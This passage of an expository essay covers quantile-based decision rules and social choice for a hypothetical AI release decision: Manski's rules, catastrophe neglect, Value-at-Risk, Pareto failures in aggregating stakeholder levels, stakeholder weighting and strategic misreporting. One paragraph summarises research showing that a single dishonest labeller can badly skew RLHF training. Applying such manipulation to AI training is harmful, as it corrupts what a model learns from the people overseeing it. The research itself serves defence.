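At a level of 0.05, F's quantile is a serious incident, because that outcome has a 10% chance under F, while S's is little change. A user who decides by the 0.05-quantile therefore prefers S. At 0.9, the quantiles are a large benefit for F and a moderate one for S, so F is preferred. At 0.5, both are a moderate benefit and the plans tie. The choice between lower and upper quantiles matters only when the accumulated probability equals τ exactly. At 0.4, for example, the lower quantile of both plans is little change and the upper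 quantile is a moderate benefit.

As with grades, changing the numbers without changing their order can't affect a quantile comparison, but it can affect expected utility. If we number the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3, F has the higher expected utility, at 1.70 against 1.63, but if we number them 0, 5, 6 and 7, S does, at 5.55 against 5.30. Each quantile is the same outcome under both numberings, because renumbering doesn't change the accumulated probabilities.

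The same property helps statisticians who study answers on ordered scales. Kaplan and Zhao (2025) show when such answers imply that certain quantiles of an underlying variable are higher in one group than in another, whatever the variable's scale. Their results depend on assumptions about where each group draws the line between one answer and the next. Bond and Lang had earlier found it nearly impossible to compare the groups' means.

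### Manski's two rules

Expected utility had dominated applied research since the early 1950s. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) asked whether rational choice under uncertainty could do without cardinal utility. He proposed maximising a chosen quantile and also studied an older rule, which maximises the chance of an outcome better than some fixed threshold. Under the older rule, if the threshold is a serious incident, the users choose S, which has a 98% chance of a better outcome, compared with 90% for F. If the threshold is a moderate benefit, they choose F, which has a 20% chance of a better outcome, compared with 5% for S.

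Arrow pointed out that the threshold rule is a special case of expected utility, in which every outcome above the threshold has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0. Manski grants this but notes that the rule behaves very differently from expected utility rules in general, since relabelling the outcomes and the threshold in the same way never changes the choice.

One of these two rules helps to compute the other. Gilbert, Weng and Xu, in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy with the best quantile in the kind of model used for the warehouse inspector. Their algorithm picks a candidate outcome and finds the policy with the highest chance of beating it. If that chance is above 1 − τ, the policy's lower τ-quantile is better than the candidate, so the algorithm tries a better outcome. Otherwise it tries a worse one. The method needs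 an order over complete histories but no numerical rewards.

A basic test for any such rule is whether it respects first-order stochastic dominance. One plan dominates another if, for every outcome, its chance of that outcome or worse is no higher, and for at least one outcome it is lower. The dominating plan's quantile is then at least as high at every level, so a quantile rule never prefers the dominated plan. Neither F nor S dominates the other, because S has a smaller chance of a serious incident but a larger chance of falling short of a large benefit.

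A quantile rule can still be indifferent between a plan and one that dominates it. Suppose a safeguard halves F's chance of a serious incident to 5% and makes little change 5 percentage points more likely. The safeguarded plan dominates F, but its quantile is higher only at levels above 0.05 and up to 0.10, so a stakeholder who decides by the median is indifferent between the two. Manski thought these indifferences too broad to be reasonable and suggested using a sequence of levels, each breaking ties left by the previous one. Someone who starts at 0.5 and breaks ties at 0.1 prefers the safeguarded plan.

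In expected utility theory, the curvature of the utility function expresses how cautious a person is. Ordinal utility has no meaningful curvature, so the quantile level expresses caution instead. Manski calls one plan riskier than another if its cumulative probabilities, taken from the worst outcome to the best, start higher and end lower. F is riskier than S by this definition. Everyone with a level of 0.4 or less likes S at least as well as F, and everyone with a higher level likes F at least as well as S. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, describes the level as a measure of aversion to downside risk, with aversion strongest at 0 and weakest at 1.

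Interest in the idea has grown since. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) applies quantile preferences to the US central bank and credits the published version of Manski's paper with introducing them.

### What the axioms commit a person to

*An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) characterises quantiles by three conditions: ordinal covariance (the relabelling condition from Chambers's earlier work on welfare levels), respect for stochastic dominance, and a technical form of continuity. Much of the reasoning about grades also applies here, with probability replacing the share of stakeholders.

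Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, use only the first condition, in a slightly stronger form. They also allow relabellings with flat stretches, which merge neighbouring outcomes into one. If a rule depends only on the distribution, and every such continuous relabelling changes the rule's result in the same way as it changes the outcomes, then the rule must be a lower or upper quantile. Respect for dominance follows without a separate axiom. The condition can't be extended to relabellings that jump, because no rule would then satisfy it.

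Both results take the probabilities as given. Rostek instead uses five axioms to derive the quantile level and a person's beliefs together from their choices between uncertain prospects. The central axiom, pivotal monotonicity, requires every prospect to contain a pivotal event. As long as the other outcomes stay on the same side of the pivotal outcome, the person cares only whether the pivotal outcome gets better or worse. For a user who judges F by its median, the pivotal event is the one that brings a moderate benefit. Turning the serious incident into a disaster, or the large benefit into a spectacular one, does not change that user's evaluation of F.

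The usual way to find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely is to ask which they would rather bet on. This test fails for a median maximiser, who is indifferent between a bet that wins with probability 0.3 and one that wins with probability 0.2, because the median result of both is to lose. Rostek's solution is to add the same third event to each bet. If its probability is 0.25, the chances of winning become 0.55 and 0.45, and the person now prefers the first bet. A further axiom ensures that such comparisons are consistent with ordinary probabilities. For levels strictly between 0 and 1, the choices determine a unique set of probabilities. At 0 and 1 they don't, because someone who looks only at the worst or best case cares which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

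These axioms probably don't give anyone a reason to become a quantile maximiser. A critic who thinks the severity of a disaster should matter will reject pivotal monotonicity. The theorem is more useful as a statement of what the rule involves.

### Decisions in several steps

Suppose a stakeholder with a level of 0.1 supports a pilot release that raises a warning half the time. Without a warning, the result is a large benefit. After a warning, the group can stop, which changes little, or continue, with an 85% chance of a large benefit and a 15% chance of a serious incident.

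Before the pilot, a plan to continue after a warning has only a 7.5% chance of ending in an incident, so its 0.1-quantile is a large benefit. A plan to stop has a 50% chance of little change, so its 0.1-quantile is little change. The stakeholder therefore plans to continue. After a warning, the chance of an incident is 15%, so the 0.1-quantile of continuing falls to a serious incident. The stakeholder now wants to stop.

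Gilbert and colleagues deal with this inconsistency by holding the decision-maker to the original plan, because choosing afresh at every step can lead to a dominated result. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) shows that carrying out the best plan requires the level to change over time. In the pilot, all of the tolerated 10% falls on the half of cases with a warning, so the level after a warning has to rise to 0.2, at which continuing looks best. The arithmetic is right, but it's odd to ask someone to tolerate more risk because a warning has gone off.

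Another solution is to apply the same level at every step and work backwards. de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, give a plan at time t the value

V_t = u(c_t) + βQ_τ(V_{t+1}),

where c_t is what the person receives in that period and β, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent. In the pilot, the stakeholder would both plan to stop after a warning and actually stop.

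The resulting value is no longer a quantile of the final outcome. Working backwards, we rate continuing after a warning as equivalent to a serious incident. Because a warning has a 50% chance, the whole plan is then also rated as a serious incident, even though an incident has only a 7.5% chance. Averages don't have this problem, because averaging the averages from a later stage gives the overall average. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists this property, the law of iterated expectations, among those that quantiles lack.

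The formula also adds utilities from different periods, so the size of the differences between utilities matters. De Castro and Galvao acknowledge that this looks cardinal, while the treatment of chance is purely ordinal. They reply that the sum follows from a plausible axiom, under which a plan that is at least as good however events turn out is at least as good overall. They also see an advantage in using the quantile level to describe a person's attitude to risk and the curvature of u to describe their willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later, because standard expected utility can't separate the two. Still, a group using this formula needs more than a ranking of outcomes whenever a plan has outcomes in several periods.

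### A catastrophe below the quantile

Suppose a risky plan brings a large benefit with 97% probability and a catastrophe with 3%, while a safe plan brings a moderate benefit for certain. At a level of 0.05, the risky plan's quantile is the large benefit, because the catastrophe's probability is below 5%. The rule therefore selects the risky plan, however bad the catastrophe is. At 0.01, the risky plan's quantile is the catastrophe, so the rule selects the safe plan.

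Under expected utility, the choice depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the large benefit is worth 10 and the moderate one 6, the risky plan is better when the catastrophe's value is above about −123 and worse when it is below that. No quantile rule can have such a threshold, because the catastrophe ranks last whether its value is −10 or −10 million.

Lowering the level helps with this plan but creates other problems. At 0.01, the rule would still reject the risky plan if its bad outcome were only slightly worse than a moderate benefit, even though that means giving up a 97% chance of a large benefit. It would also accept a plan with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe. A group that approved a hundred such plans, with independent risks, would have about a 60% chance of at least one catastrophe.

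*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls the underlying property locality: the chosen value stays the same when probability is moved only among outcomes above it, or only among outcomes below it. Locality also holds for a wider family of rules that let the tolerated probability vary with the outcome. For example, a group might tolerate a 5% chance of a minor setback but only a 1% chance of a catastrophe. It would then reject the risky plan without having to assign the catastrophe a numerical value. However, someone would have to set a tolerance for each outcome, since the order of the outcomes doesn't determine the tolerances.

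This neglect can lead people to refuse insurance altogether. A homeowner with a level of 0.05 and a 3% risk of fire would refuse fire insurance at any price, because the premium lowers the 0.05-quantile of their wealth and the payout never raises it. In Rostek's model of insurance sold at a fair price, risk-averse people who maximise expected utility all take full cover when it is available. Among quantile maximisers, only those with a level of 0 do so, and some buy no cover at all.

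Banks and insurers have long argued about the same problem. Their standard measure of risk, Value-at-Risk, is a quantile of the distribution of losses. If a bank has at most a 5% chance of losing more than £10 million, its Value-at-Risk at the 5% level is no more than £10 million, whether the larger losses would be £11 million or enough to ruin it. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues also criticised the measure because it can penalise diversification. Suppose each of two borrowers has an independent 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. If a bank lends £200 to one of them, its chance of any loss is below 5%, so its Value-at-Risk is zero. If it lends £100 to each, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so its Value-at-Risk is £100.

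Rostek answers that banks typically use Value-at-Risk as a limit while maximising average returns, which is different from maximising a quantile. On this view, Artzner and colleagues showed only that Value-at-Risk omits information about risk that matters to people who care about averages. A true quantile maximiser doesn't value diversification for its own sake. But Rostek concludes that nobody should use the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern, which concedes much of the practical objection.

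According to Fadina and colleagues, recent versions of the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing Value-at-Risk with Expected Shortfall, though Value-at-Risk is still widely used. Expected Shortfall is the average of the outcomes in the tail. For the risky plan, three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases are the catastrophe and two-fifths are the large benefit. The average therefore keeps falling as the catastrophe gets worse, and someone has to say how bad the catastrophe is in order to calculate it.

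### When nobody can measure the extremes

Ignoring the size of extreme outcomes can also be an advantage. Rostek points out that a few outliers can determine an average, and that some heavy-tailed distributions have no average. Outcomes such as careers or letter grades may have an order but no natural numerical values to average. Using an intermediate quantile is less extreme than looking only at the worst case, which also avoids these problems but would stop a person from ever investing or driving a car.

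Service companies have another reason to use quantiles, since they want nearly all customers to be satisfied, not just the average one. Gilbert and colleagues cite Amazon, which reported optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

In the release decision, the stakeholders may be unable to tell whether a catastrophe is worth −50 or −500. If it has a 3% chance, the first figure gives the risky plan an expected utility of 8.2 and the second gives −5.3, so the choice depends on a guess. A quantile rule at 0.01 picks the safe plan in both cases. But its choice depends heavily on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.9% or 1.1%, and estimates for rare events are usually less precise than that. The rule works well when the probabilities are better known than the stakes, or when an extreme figure is probably an error. Neither condition holds for a release whose main danger is a rare disaster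 that has never happened.

### One level for several stakeholders

Stakeholders may agree on the ranking of outcomes and their probabilities but disagree about how cautious to be. Suppose a regulator judges lotteries by their 0.1-quantile and a developer judges them by their median. An obvious compromise is to average the two levels and use the 0.3-quantile for the group. Suppose they then compare lottery X, which pays 2 with 40% probability and 6 with 60%, with lottery Y, which pays 1 with 20% probability and 5 with 80%.

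| Level | Quantile of X | Quantile of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (regulator) | 2 | 1 | X |
| 0.3 (average) | 2 | 5 | Y |
| 0.5 (developer) | 6 | 5 | X |

Both stakeholders prefer X, but the compromise picks Y, which violates the Pareto principle. This happens because the 0.3-quantile depends on a part of the distribution that neither stakeholder considers.

Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, calls 0.3 a phantom level and shows that the problem is general. The paper considers rules that give a lottery the value

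V(X) = ∫ Q_u(X) dμ(u).

This is a weighted average of the lottery's quantiles, where μ distributes a total weight of 1 over the levels from 0 to 1. Putting all the weight on one level gives a single-quantile rule, and spreading it evenly gives the ordinary mean. If the weight covers only the lowest 5% of levels, the result is a tail average like Expected Shortfall.

Nguyen derives this family from five axioms. The value of a lottery depends only on the distribution of its payoffs. A lottery that pays at least as much as another in every case has at least as high a value. Adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the value. If the payoffs of two lotteries always rise and fall together, the value of their sum is the sum of their values. The fifth axiom is a technical continuity condition.

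The main theorem gives the conditions under which the weights satisfy the Pareto principle. The weak form of the principle requires the group to find X at least as good as Y whenever every stakeholder does. It holds exactly when all the weight lies on levels that some stakeholder uses. The strong form, which is the strict Pareto principle that maximin violated, holds exactly when every stakeholder's level also gets some weight.

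One half of the proof is short. If only the stakeholders' own levels carry weight, the group's comparison of X with Y is a weighted sum of their separate comparisons, and a sum of terms that are zero or more can't be negative. For the other half, take a lottery Y whose payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its u-quantile is simply u. Then construct X by lowering the quantiles slightly everywhere except at 0.1 and 0.5, for instance to

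u − ε(u − 0.1)²(u − 0.5)².

If ε is small enough, these numbers still increase with u, so they are the quantiles of some lottery. The regulator and the developer are both indifferent between X and Y. But if the group puts any weight on other levels, it values X below Y, which violates the weak Pareto principle.

Misplacing a small amount of weight does little harm. When every stakeholder's quantile is the same for two lotteries, the group's values for them differ by at most the misplaced weight times the larger of the two payoff ranges. With 2% of the weight on phantom levels and payoffs between 0 and 10, the difference is at most 0.2.

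If a group uses a single quantile level, the weak Pareto principle requires it to be the level of one of the stakeholders, so the group always ranks lotteries as that stakeholder does. The strong Pareto principle rules this out too, unless all stakeholders have the same level. Nguyen calls the single-level case a dictatorship and compares it to Arrow's theorem.

That comparison is slightly too harsh. The theorem applies to one set of levels at a time, so a group can still decide that the stakeholder with the median level will prevail, and that may be someone else if the levels change. This resembles the rank dictatorship among grades more than rule by a named person. But for any given set of levels, the other stakeholders have no influence over how the group ranks the lotteries.

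### Averaging the outcomes instead

The group can avoid phantom levels by averaging the stakeholders' quantile values and leaving their levels alone. If stakeholder i has level τ_i and weight λ_i, and the weights add up to 1, the group's value is

V(X) = λ₁Q_τ₁(X) + … + λₙQ_τₙ(X).

With equal weights, X is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and Y is worth (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so the group ranks X above Y, as both stakeholders do. Nguyen shows that such a rule always satisfies the weak Pareto principle, and that it satisfies the strong Pareto principle if each represented level has positive weight.

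The result resembles a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states it, if all individuals and the planner maximise expected utility, the Pareto principle leads to utilitarianism. Quantile maximisers likewise end up with a weighted sum.

But the sum depends on more than the order of the payoffs, so it loses what made quantiles attractive. Suppose a third lottery, Z, pays 3 for certain. The regulator prefers it to X, by 3 to 2, and the developer prefers X, by 6 to 3. The group's values are 4 for X and 3 for Z, so it chooses X. If the payoffs only stand for an order, we can relabel 3 as 4.5 and leave the other payoffs as they are. Neither stakeholder's preference changes, but Z is now worth 4.5 and the group chooses it. An average makes sense for money or lives saved, but not for a list running from "serious incident" to "large benefit".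 The axioms behind the average already assume more than an order, since they involve adding a sure amount to a payoff, which has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

Fadina and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for preferences, which limits the other ordinal rules a group could use. Suppose a group's ranking of lotteries depends only on their distributions and on the order of outcomes, and the group can always name a sure outcome that it finds exactly as good as a given lottery. Unless the group is indifferent to everything or prefers worse outcomes, it must then rank lotteries by a single quantile. By Nguyen's result, that quantile must be at one stakeholder's level. The group could instead use a sequence like Manski's, following the regulator's level first and the developer's only to break ties. This satisfies the strong Pareto principle and uses only the order of outcomes, but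 the regulator still prevails whenever the two disagree. The group could also vote between lotteries, but majorities can contradict each other.

### When an intermediate level is acceptable

The compromise level of 0.3 failed on a comparison between two uncertain lotteries. Nguyen also considers a weaker condition that applies only when one side of the comparison is a sure outcome. If every stakeholder finds a lottery at least as good as a sure outcome, the group must too, and if every stakeholder finds the lottery no better than the sure outcome, the group must agree.

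This condition allows the group to use any level from the stakeholders' lowest to their highest. If X's 0.1-quantile is at least 3, its 0.3-quantile must be too, because quantiles never fall as the level rises. Likewise, if the 0.5-quantile is at most 3, so is the 0.3-quantile. The group can also spread its weight over several levels in this range. Nguyen interprets the stakeholders as experts who compare an investment with a sure return. An investor who follows the condition is then never more pessimistic than the most pessimistic expert or more optimistic than the most optimistic one.

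For the release decision, this is enough when the alternative has a known result, as withholding (W) might if keeping the system in the laboratory leaves things as they are. But this doesn't protect the group in a choice between F and S, where both results are uncertain and the group could again pick the plan that everyone likes less.

An intermediate level also works if all the lotteries have the same shape, meaning that each is a shifted and stretched copy of one benchmark. The u-quantile of every lottery then has the form a + bz(u), where z(u) is the benchmark's u-quantile and b is positive. The difference between two lotteries at level u is a constant plus a multiple of z(u). If that difference favours X at both 0.1 and 0.5, it favours X at every level in between, because it is linear in z(u) and a straight line that is positive at both ends of an interval is positive throughout. The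 lotteries only need to match the benchmark in this way at the levels used by the stakeholders and the group.

Under this restriction, averaging the quantile values gives the same result as using one particular level. The group finds that level by averaging the benchmark's quantiles and converting the result back into a level. For a normal distribution, levels of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to −1.28 and 0, which average −0.64. This converts back to a level of about 0.26, not 0.3, the simple average of the two levels. Nguyen applies the method to an investment committee whose members have levels of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.90. With equal weights, their joint level is 0.452, compared with 0.483 for a simple average. If returns are normally distributed, the committee can maximise the average return minus 0.121 times the standard deviation.

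This is convenient for portfolios if their returns share a shape, but a shared shape is much less plausible for release plans. If a plan has a small chance of catastrophe, its distribution of outcomes has a long tail on one side, and shifting and stretching the distribution cannot remove that tail.

### Disagreement about the outcomes themselves

So far the stakeholders have shared a single list of outcomes from worst to best, but in the release decision they probably wouldn't. An outcome in which the system spreads quickly and puts many people out of work could be near the top of the developer's list and at the bottom of the affected group's. The 0.1-quantile of F is then a different outcome for each of them, and they have no common payoff to average. They can still use their quantiles to rank the plans and combine the rankings by Borda or majority rule, with the problems those rules bring.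 To compare how each party would fare, they need a shared scale like the one behind the grades.

Even with a shared scale, the group must decide whether to take the quantile before or after combining stakeholders. Suppose a plan has a 4% chance of ruining the users and a 4% chance of ruining the affected group, but never ruins both. If each stakeholder takes their own 0.05-quantile and the group then uses the lowest, the result is not ruin, because each party's risk is below 5%. If the group instead finds the worst-off party in every possible outcome and then takes the 0.05-quantile, the result is ruin, because the chance that somebody is ruined is 8%. With twenty parties who each face a 4% chance of ruin, and no two ever ruined together, that chance would be 80%, but the result under the first method would still not be ruin.

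## Whose rankings count, and whether they are reported honestly

So far, the release decision has had the same four stakeholders, each with one ranking and an equal say. Somebody had to choose these stakeholders before applying any rule, and the stakeholders then had to report their true preferences. Choosing different stakeholders can change the winner, and so can a dishonest ranking.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three choices that a designer has to make: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers can't leave these choices to the procedure, because it can't run until somebody has made them. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

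### Who gets a ranking

Recent writers on AI define stakeholders broadly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts everyone directly or indirectly affected by a system's creation or deployment. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, do the same and expect stakeholders to often include the general public. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises a difficulty with this breadth by asking whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system open to the public.

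Being affected may also be the wrong test. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) gives the example of a for-profit prison owner whose business a new technology would heavily affect. The owner passes the test, though nobody has a special obligation to protect the business. The paper therefore considers legitimacy, meaning whether there is a moral or contractual obligation to the party, and an older scheme that adds power and urgency. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes this scheme for not specifying which quality a manager should put first. In the release decision, for example, the developer has the most power, but the affected group may well have the most urgent claim.

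Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that controls the system off their list because the company makes the final decision and can influence it in other ways. Without the developer, licensed-only release (L) beats staged release (S), full release (F) and withholding (W), each by 2–1. Leaving the developer out makes sense if the question is what the public should ask of the developer, but less sense if the four parties are looking for a plan they can all accept.

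Some parties can't submit a ranking. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, Baum notes, and future generations can't answer a survey. A proxy has to rank the options for them, and someone else has to choose the proxy. If AI systems' own rankings also counted, someone could outvote everyone else by making enough copies of a system.

Even people who can answer may express different preferences depending on the method used to elicit them. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A car that learned from this person's driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. The users in the release decision might rank S first in a survey but rush to sign up for anything available, which would suggest they prefer F. If we swap F and S in their ranking, S loses its lead under Borda's rule and ties with L at 7 points.

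### One ranking for a group or one for each member

Suppose there are a million users, 50,000 affected people, 500 people at the developer and 20 officials at the regulator. If each person submits a ranking and agrees with the rest of their group, majority rule reproduces the users' ranking, because they outnumber everyone else combined. If each group gets one ranking, 20 officials count for as much as a million users. Baum discusses both dangers. Giving each person one vote allows a tyranny of the majority, and voting by group makes the result depend on how people are divided into groups, as with gerrymandered districts.

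A single ranking also hides disagreement within a group. Suppose 60% of users prefer S to L, 40% prefer L to S, and each of the other parties is unanimous. If the users cast their whole vote for S, S and L tie 2–2. If they split it in proportion, L wins by 2.4 votes to 1.6. If the users divide equally among the three rankings that produced the cycle of F, L and W, majority voting within the group produces the same cycle, so they have no ranking to submit.

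Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, model groups with different voting weights choosing between two options. Each group wants to maximise its members' expected welfare, and decides in advance how their votes will determine the way it casts its weight. Whatever the other groups do, a group's best strategy is winner-take-all, which gives its whole weight to the option that most of its members prefer. Holding back some of that weight could only make that option less likely to win.

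But when every group does this, a group that splits 51 to 49 has the same effect as one that is unanimous. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that if every group has less than half the total weight, some other arrangement would be better for all of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best strategy leaves all of them worse off than they could be.

In one example, the voters are in Florida and New York, which have 29 electoral votes each, and Wyoming, which has 3. Each state's score ranges from −1, if its voters never get the result they prefer, to 1, if they always do. Under winner-take-all, any two states can outvote the third, so each state scores 0.250. If the states split their electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, Florida and New York rise to 0.332, but Wyoming falls to 0.034. If the states have equal weight and split their votes, all three score 0.271. When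 there are many groups with independent and evenly balanced preferences, ordinary proportional splitting is better for everyone than winner-take-all.

The proofs cover only two options. With four, a group could do something similar by dividing its seat among its factions and submitting a ranking for each. But the users who prefer S would still have a reason to insist on voting as a bloc.

### How much weight each ranking has

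S and L tie 2–2 when each of the four stakeholders has one seat. Giving the developer a second seat makes S win 3–2, and giving the affected group a second seat instead makes L win 3–2. One could argue that the affected group deserves more weight because it bears the harm, or that the developer does because it paid for the system. Both arguments depend on how much each party has at stake, which rankings don't record, so the rankings alone can't justify either change.

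Equal weights are not neutral either. If the organisers list business users and private users separately, and both share the users' ranking, S also wins 3–2. Listing near-duplicate stakeholders can therefore change the result, much as listing near-duplicate options can.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) considers weighting people by their stakes, so that a large group with little at stake can't automatically override a small group that bears the consequences. It acknowledges that stakes can be uncertain and hard to compare, and that people may misreport them strategically. Weighting by stakes also brings back the comparisons between people that rankings were supposed to avoid.

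Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal treatment is right when a system affects some people far more than others. They also point out that a system could treat everyone equally by ignoring them all. They suggest choosing the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. This would make the choice more legitimate, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

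Often nobody openly decides whose rankings count. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) observe that when companies train AI models on people's judgments, whoever recruits those people implicitly sets how much weight different people's preferences get. The paper makes the effect of different weights easier to see but leaves open who should choose them.

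A group's share of the weight also doesn't guarantee it the same share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) examines a method that represents each person's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, and averages the vectors. A minority that makes up 30% of the population gets its way less than 30% of the time, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the two groups want exactly opposite things, so the majority's vector is v and the minority's is −v. The average is 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v, which points the same way as v, so the majority wins every decision.

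### The regulator as a voter or a legal limit

In the example, the regulator has a vote like everyone else. Similarly, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) lists government, including regulatory agencies, as one stakeholder alongside technology companies, charities and news publishers. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that regulators could represent a public that lacks the expertise to take part directly. On that view, the regulator's preference for L over S is an informed opinion about policy, which others may reasonably outvote. But if the users and the affected group also have seats, the regulator may represent the same people a second time.

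The alternative is to treat the regulator's position as a limit on what the others may choose. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) base the law's authority on the public and accountable processes that ideally produce it, and describe legal compliance as a lower bound. They discuss how AI systems should behave, but the same reasoning applies to a release, so if the law forbids F, a large vote for F doesn't make it lawful.

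If the regulator rules out F instead of voting, it is certain to stop F but loses its influence over the choice between S and L. The other three stakeholders then choose S over both L and W, each by 2–1. If the regulator rules out F and keeps its vote, S and L tie 2–2 again. They also tie under Borda, with 5 points each, because S's lead came partly from its position relative to F.

Extra seats can't reproduce the effect of a limit. To be sure of preventing a majority for F, the regulator would need at least half the seats, and could then block the others on every other comparison too. Limits and weights are easier to convert into each other with cardinal utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Calculating that weight requires knowing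 the sizes of everyone's gains and losses.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises two objections to treating the law as a fixed limit: legal regimes can conflict, and following the spirit of a law means judging its purpose, which brings back disputes about values. A developer that releases a system in several countries may face both.

It is probably best to separate what the law prohibits from what the regulator prefers. Legal prohibitions should limit the options, and the regulator's preferences among the lawful options should count as preferences, if they count at all. The ranking L, S, W, F doesn't distinguish the two, because F may be last because it is illegal or merely because the regulator dislikes it.

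### How lying pays under Borda

Even after the list and the weights are fixed, the affected group can do better under Borda by lying about its ranking. Its true ranking is W, L, S, F, and S wins when everyone is honest. Reporting L, W, F, S instead moves L up one place and S down one. L then wins by 8 points to 7, and the group prefers L to S.

| What the stakeholders report | F | S | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
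| Everyone is honest | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| The affected group reports L, W, F, S | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| The developer also reports S, F, W, L | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| All four exaggerate in this way | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The developer can cancel the lie with a false ranking that puts S first and L last. If the users copy the developer and the regulator copies the affected group, all four options tie. F could then win a random tie-break, even though three of the four stakeholders prefer S. Lying is therefore risky for a group that has to guess what the others will report. The affected group, for example, could end up with the plan it likes least.

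### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every profile of strict rankings, always picks a single option, and can pick at least three different options depending on the profile. In a dictatorship, the same stakeholder always gets their favourite of the options that the rule can pick. The theorem does not apply to a rule that only chooses between two fixed options, such as majority rule between S and L.

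The first step of a proof shows how strong a requirement strategyproofness is. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks S, and one stakeholder then changes their ranking but keeps every option that was below S below it. The rule must still pick S. Suppose it switched to L instead. If the stakeholder originally preferred L to S, they could have got L by reporting the new ranking. If they originally preferred S, they still do, and they could get S back by reporting the old ranking. Either way, the stakeholder could gain by lying, which strategyproofness rules out. The winner therefore can't depend on much of the information in each ranking. Arrow's independence condition has a similar effect, and a similar argument then shows that the rule must have a dictator.

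The theorem applies only when every profile is possible. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the line from open to closed, the group can choose the second most open of the four favourites, which is S, and nobody can pull the result towards their own favourite by misreporting. The same is true of median grades. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for a similar reason when stakeholders have to agree on a number, such as the maximum bias allowed in a system before its release.

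Training an AI model on people's comparisons creates the same incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest labeller can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a labeller who disagrees with all the others gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has. The method it proposes uses the median of the labellers' estimated preferences on each feature, and is approximately strategyproof if the model can adjust each feature independently.

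### Honest lotteries

Choosing by lottery helps only to a limited extent. In 1977 Gibbard proved that with three or more options, the only strategyproof and efficient lottery rules are random dictatorships, which draw one stakeholder, with probabilities fixed in advance, and choose that stakeholder's favourite. A rule is efficient if its outcome satisfies the Pareto principle whatever the draw. It is strategyproof if the lottery from an honest report stochastically dominates, or equals, the lottery from any lie, so stakeholders can't raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities underlie their rankings.

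If each stakeholder in the release decision is equally likely to be drawn, each plan has a 25% chance. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the group ends up with F or W half the time and often misses the compromises in between. Feffer notes that this method gives a minority its proportional share of decisions, though people may not want a stranger to decide for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss has no upper limit in their model, because the method lets a majority's weak preferences override a minority's very strong ones.

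### Stakeholders who judge a lottery by a quantile

Gibbard's result depends on how people compare lotteries. Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, ask what happens if each person judges a lottery by one quantile. They show that one lottery stochastically dominates or equals another exactly when it is at least as good at every quantile level. Gibbard therefore required honest reporting to be the best choice at every level, but for a person who cares about only one level, it needs to be best only at that level.

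A person with level τ judges a lottery by a single option, its upper quantile, called the representative. The chance of something worse than the representative is at most τ, but the chance of the representative or something worse is more than τ. If a lottery gives each release plan a 25% chance, an affected group with level 0.1 judges the lottery by F, because F alone has more than a 10% chance. With level 0.6, the group judges it by L, because S and F together have a 50% chance and adding L brings the total to 75%.

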